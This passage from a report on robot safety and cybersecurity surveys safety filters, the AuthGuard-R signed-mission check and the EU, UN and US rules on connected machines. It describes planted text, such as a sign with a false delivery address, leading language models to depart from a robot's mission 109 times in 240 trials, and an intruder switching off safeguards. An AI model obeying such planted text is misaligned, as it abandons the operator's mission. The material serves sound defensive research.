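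The proof assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them immediately, and that it can brake within a known time. The real car also got its position from ten motion-capture cameras around the room, which few homes or warehouses have.

Newer work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter that keeps a robot arm, and anything it is holding, away from obstacles. In simulation, it raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the arm completed more tasks. The filter also ran on a real arm while obstacles moved and people interfered. With the filter, the arm still hit something in nearly 9% of simulated trials, so it also needs a limit on its force.

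Safety filters can lose much of their benefit when perception is poor. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that accept a safety rule in ordinary words. The filters reduced collisions, but on two tasks, grabbing and wiping, the collision rate stayed high when the filter had to locate obstacles from images.

The table lists what the three 2025 designs depend on. None of their tests gave an attacker control of the robot's computer, so the last column is inferred from the designs.

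| Safeguard | Sensors | Map | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Must recognize people and hazards | Must be accurate, with nothing false planted in it | Must run every plan through the check and stay connected to the second AI model |
| Zhang and colleagues' framework | Must give true distances | No lasting map, but a reliable record of recent steps | Must run the distance check before every forward movement |
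| Reachability analysis | Must detect every obstacle at once | Must show the obstacles where they are, and they must stay there | Must finish each check in time |

An intruder who took over the robot's computer, as Laflamme did with the G1, could switch off any safeguard that ran on it. Someone who could feed false readings to the sensors might be able to defeat a safeguard while it was still running.

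A motion check also can't detect that a robot is going to the wrong place. *AuthGuard-R* adds a second check, based on a mission that the operator signs. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and a time limit. A program without an AI model then rejects any action outside the mission, even if the action is safe. A sign with a new delivery address could mislead the model, but the program would still reject the trip because the address isn't in the signed mission.

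In 240 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, planted text led the models to depart from the mission 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 actions. This is not very surprising, because the program compares the proposed room number with a signed one and should reject any other number. The trials used no robot or simulator. On a real robot, the check could fail if the operator signed the wrong room number or the robot mistook one room for another.

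### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now cover many of the machines that researchers have hacked. The table shows where they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What a maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations No. 155 and No. 156 | Apply to all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | A system for managing cyber risks over a car's life, an assessment of each model, and protected, recorded software updates |
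| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Applies to new applications since March 2023 | A plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, secure development, updates, and a list of software components |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | A risk assessment, no known exploitable flaws at the time of sale, and repairs throughout a stated support period |
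| EU Machinery Regulation | The adopted text applies from 20 January 2027 | Controls that withstand foreseeable malicious interference, and a record of changes to safety software |

A carmaker that doesn't comply with the UN rules can lose access to the market. Hegyi and Erdődi (2025), in *Connected and Exposed*, compared 16 standards and regulations and found that many of the others are voluntary, including the US government's guidance for cars. They also found that most of the rules bind a carmaker's suppliers only indirectly, so the carmaker has to require security from them by contract.

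Section 524B covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It would have required Medtronic to have a plan for repairing its old insulin pumps before selling them, but it doesn't require makers to redesign devices that patients already have.

The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most products with software that can connect to another device or network. It excludes cars and medical devices that have their own EU rules, and products made only for defence. It requires a maker to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that a final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

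This duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw. Laflamme's work on the G1 would probably not have triggered it, because he was a researcher attacking his own robots, but the attacks in which strangers shouted at people through Ecovacs vacuums probably would have.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring an interlock. It requires, among other things, that a machine whose behaviour changes through learning stay within its defined task and space.

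None of the four was written with commands from a general-purpose AI agent in mind. If a maker builds an agent into its robot, the agent is part of the product, and the maker has to assess the agent's risks. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work for a security-monitoring product that contains a language model. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues traced each risk, including those specific to AI, to a control and then to an objective of the Act.

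The law is less clear when an owner connects somebody else's agent to a finished machine. The maker assessed the machine and its connections, but may not have assessed an agent that combines many permitted commands in an order nobody planned. Under both EU laws, a company that substantially modifies a product can take on the maker's duties. Whether connecting an agent counts as a substantial modification would depend on the new risks it creates, and a company could easily connect one without realizing that it might take on those duties.

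The benefits of the rules are also hard to judge. Hegyi and Erdődi compared what the rules require, not how secure the cars became, and Koutidis and colleagues followed the preparation of one product. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation haven't started, so nobody can measure their effects yet. A study of the UN rules could compare cars that a maker designed before and after the rules took effect, but it would have to account for how thoroughly researchers had examined each car.

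### Can a certificate keep up with AI?

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI agents have broken the idea behind the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act requires a product to have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, which is a useful promise only if finding new flaws is slow and expensive. In a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 18 real, previously unknown flaws in 54 million lines of code, for about $152 per task.

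A robot could therefore pass its assessment and become easy to attack a week later without being changed. The Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification of the product, and an attacker getting a better hacking tool does not count as one.

Mayoral-Vilches also argues that makers can't repair flaws fast enough. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time between publication and first use fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He acknowledges that attackers use fewer than 1% of published flaws and that most of the fall happened before AI agents could do such work.

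He proposes that a certificate should show that a defensive AI agent continuously protects the product. He works for Alias Robotics, which sells this kind of protection under the name Robot Immune System. In the company's tests, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives on an unprotected Unitree G1 and 14% on a protected one. On a robotic lawnmower, the figure fell from 75% to 8%.

His commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the tests only weakly support the remedy. The Robot Immune System combines an AI agent with conventional defences such as a firewall, and the published tests compare the whole package with no protection, so they can't show how much the agent contributed. One of the flaws found in the G1 test was that every robot shared the same key, which a maker can fix without an AI agent. Mayoral-Vilches also acknowledges that a defensive agent is one more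 program an intruder could attack.

The best reply to his legal argument is that the assessment before sale is only the first of a maker's duties under the Act. Throughout the support period, the maker must keep its risk assessment up to date, test the product regularly and repair flaws without delay. Koutidis and colleagues therefore describe cybersecurity under the Act as a lifecycle obligation. A maker can also use the same AI tools to find flaws before anyone else does, and a regulator could reasonably expect it to.

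This reply is convincing for a vacuum whose maker can repair a cloud service in a week, but less so for machines that must be repaired at a clinic or workshop, or whose owners never install updates. For those machines, Mayoral-Vilches is right that a duty to repair may not protect anyone in time. A continuously running agent may not help much either if the machine is too small or too old to run one.

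For such machines, a certificate could separately list the limits that hold no matter what flaws are found, such as a speed limit that nothing on the network can change. Buyers would then know which protections remained when someone found a new flaw.
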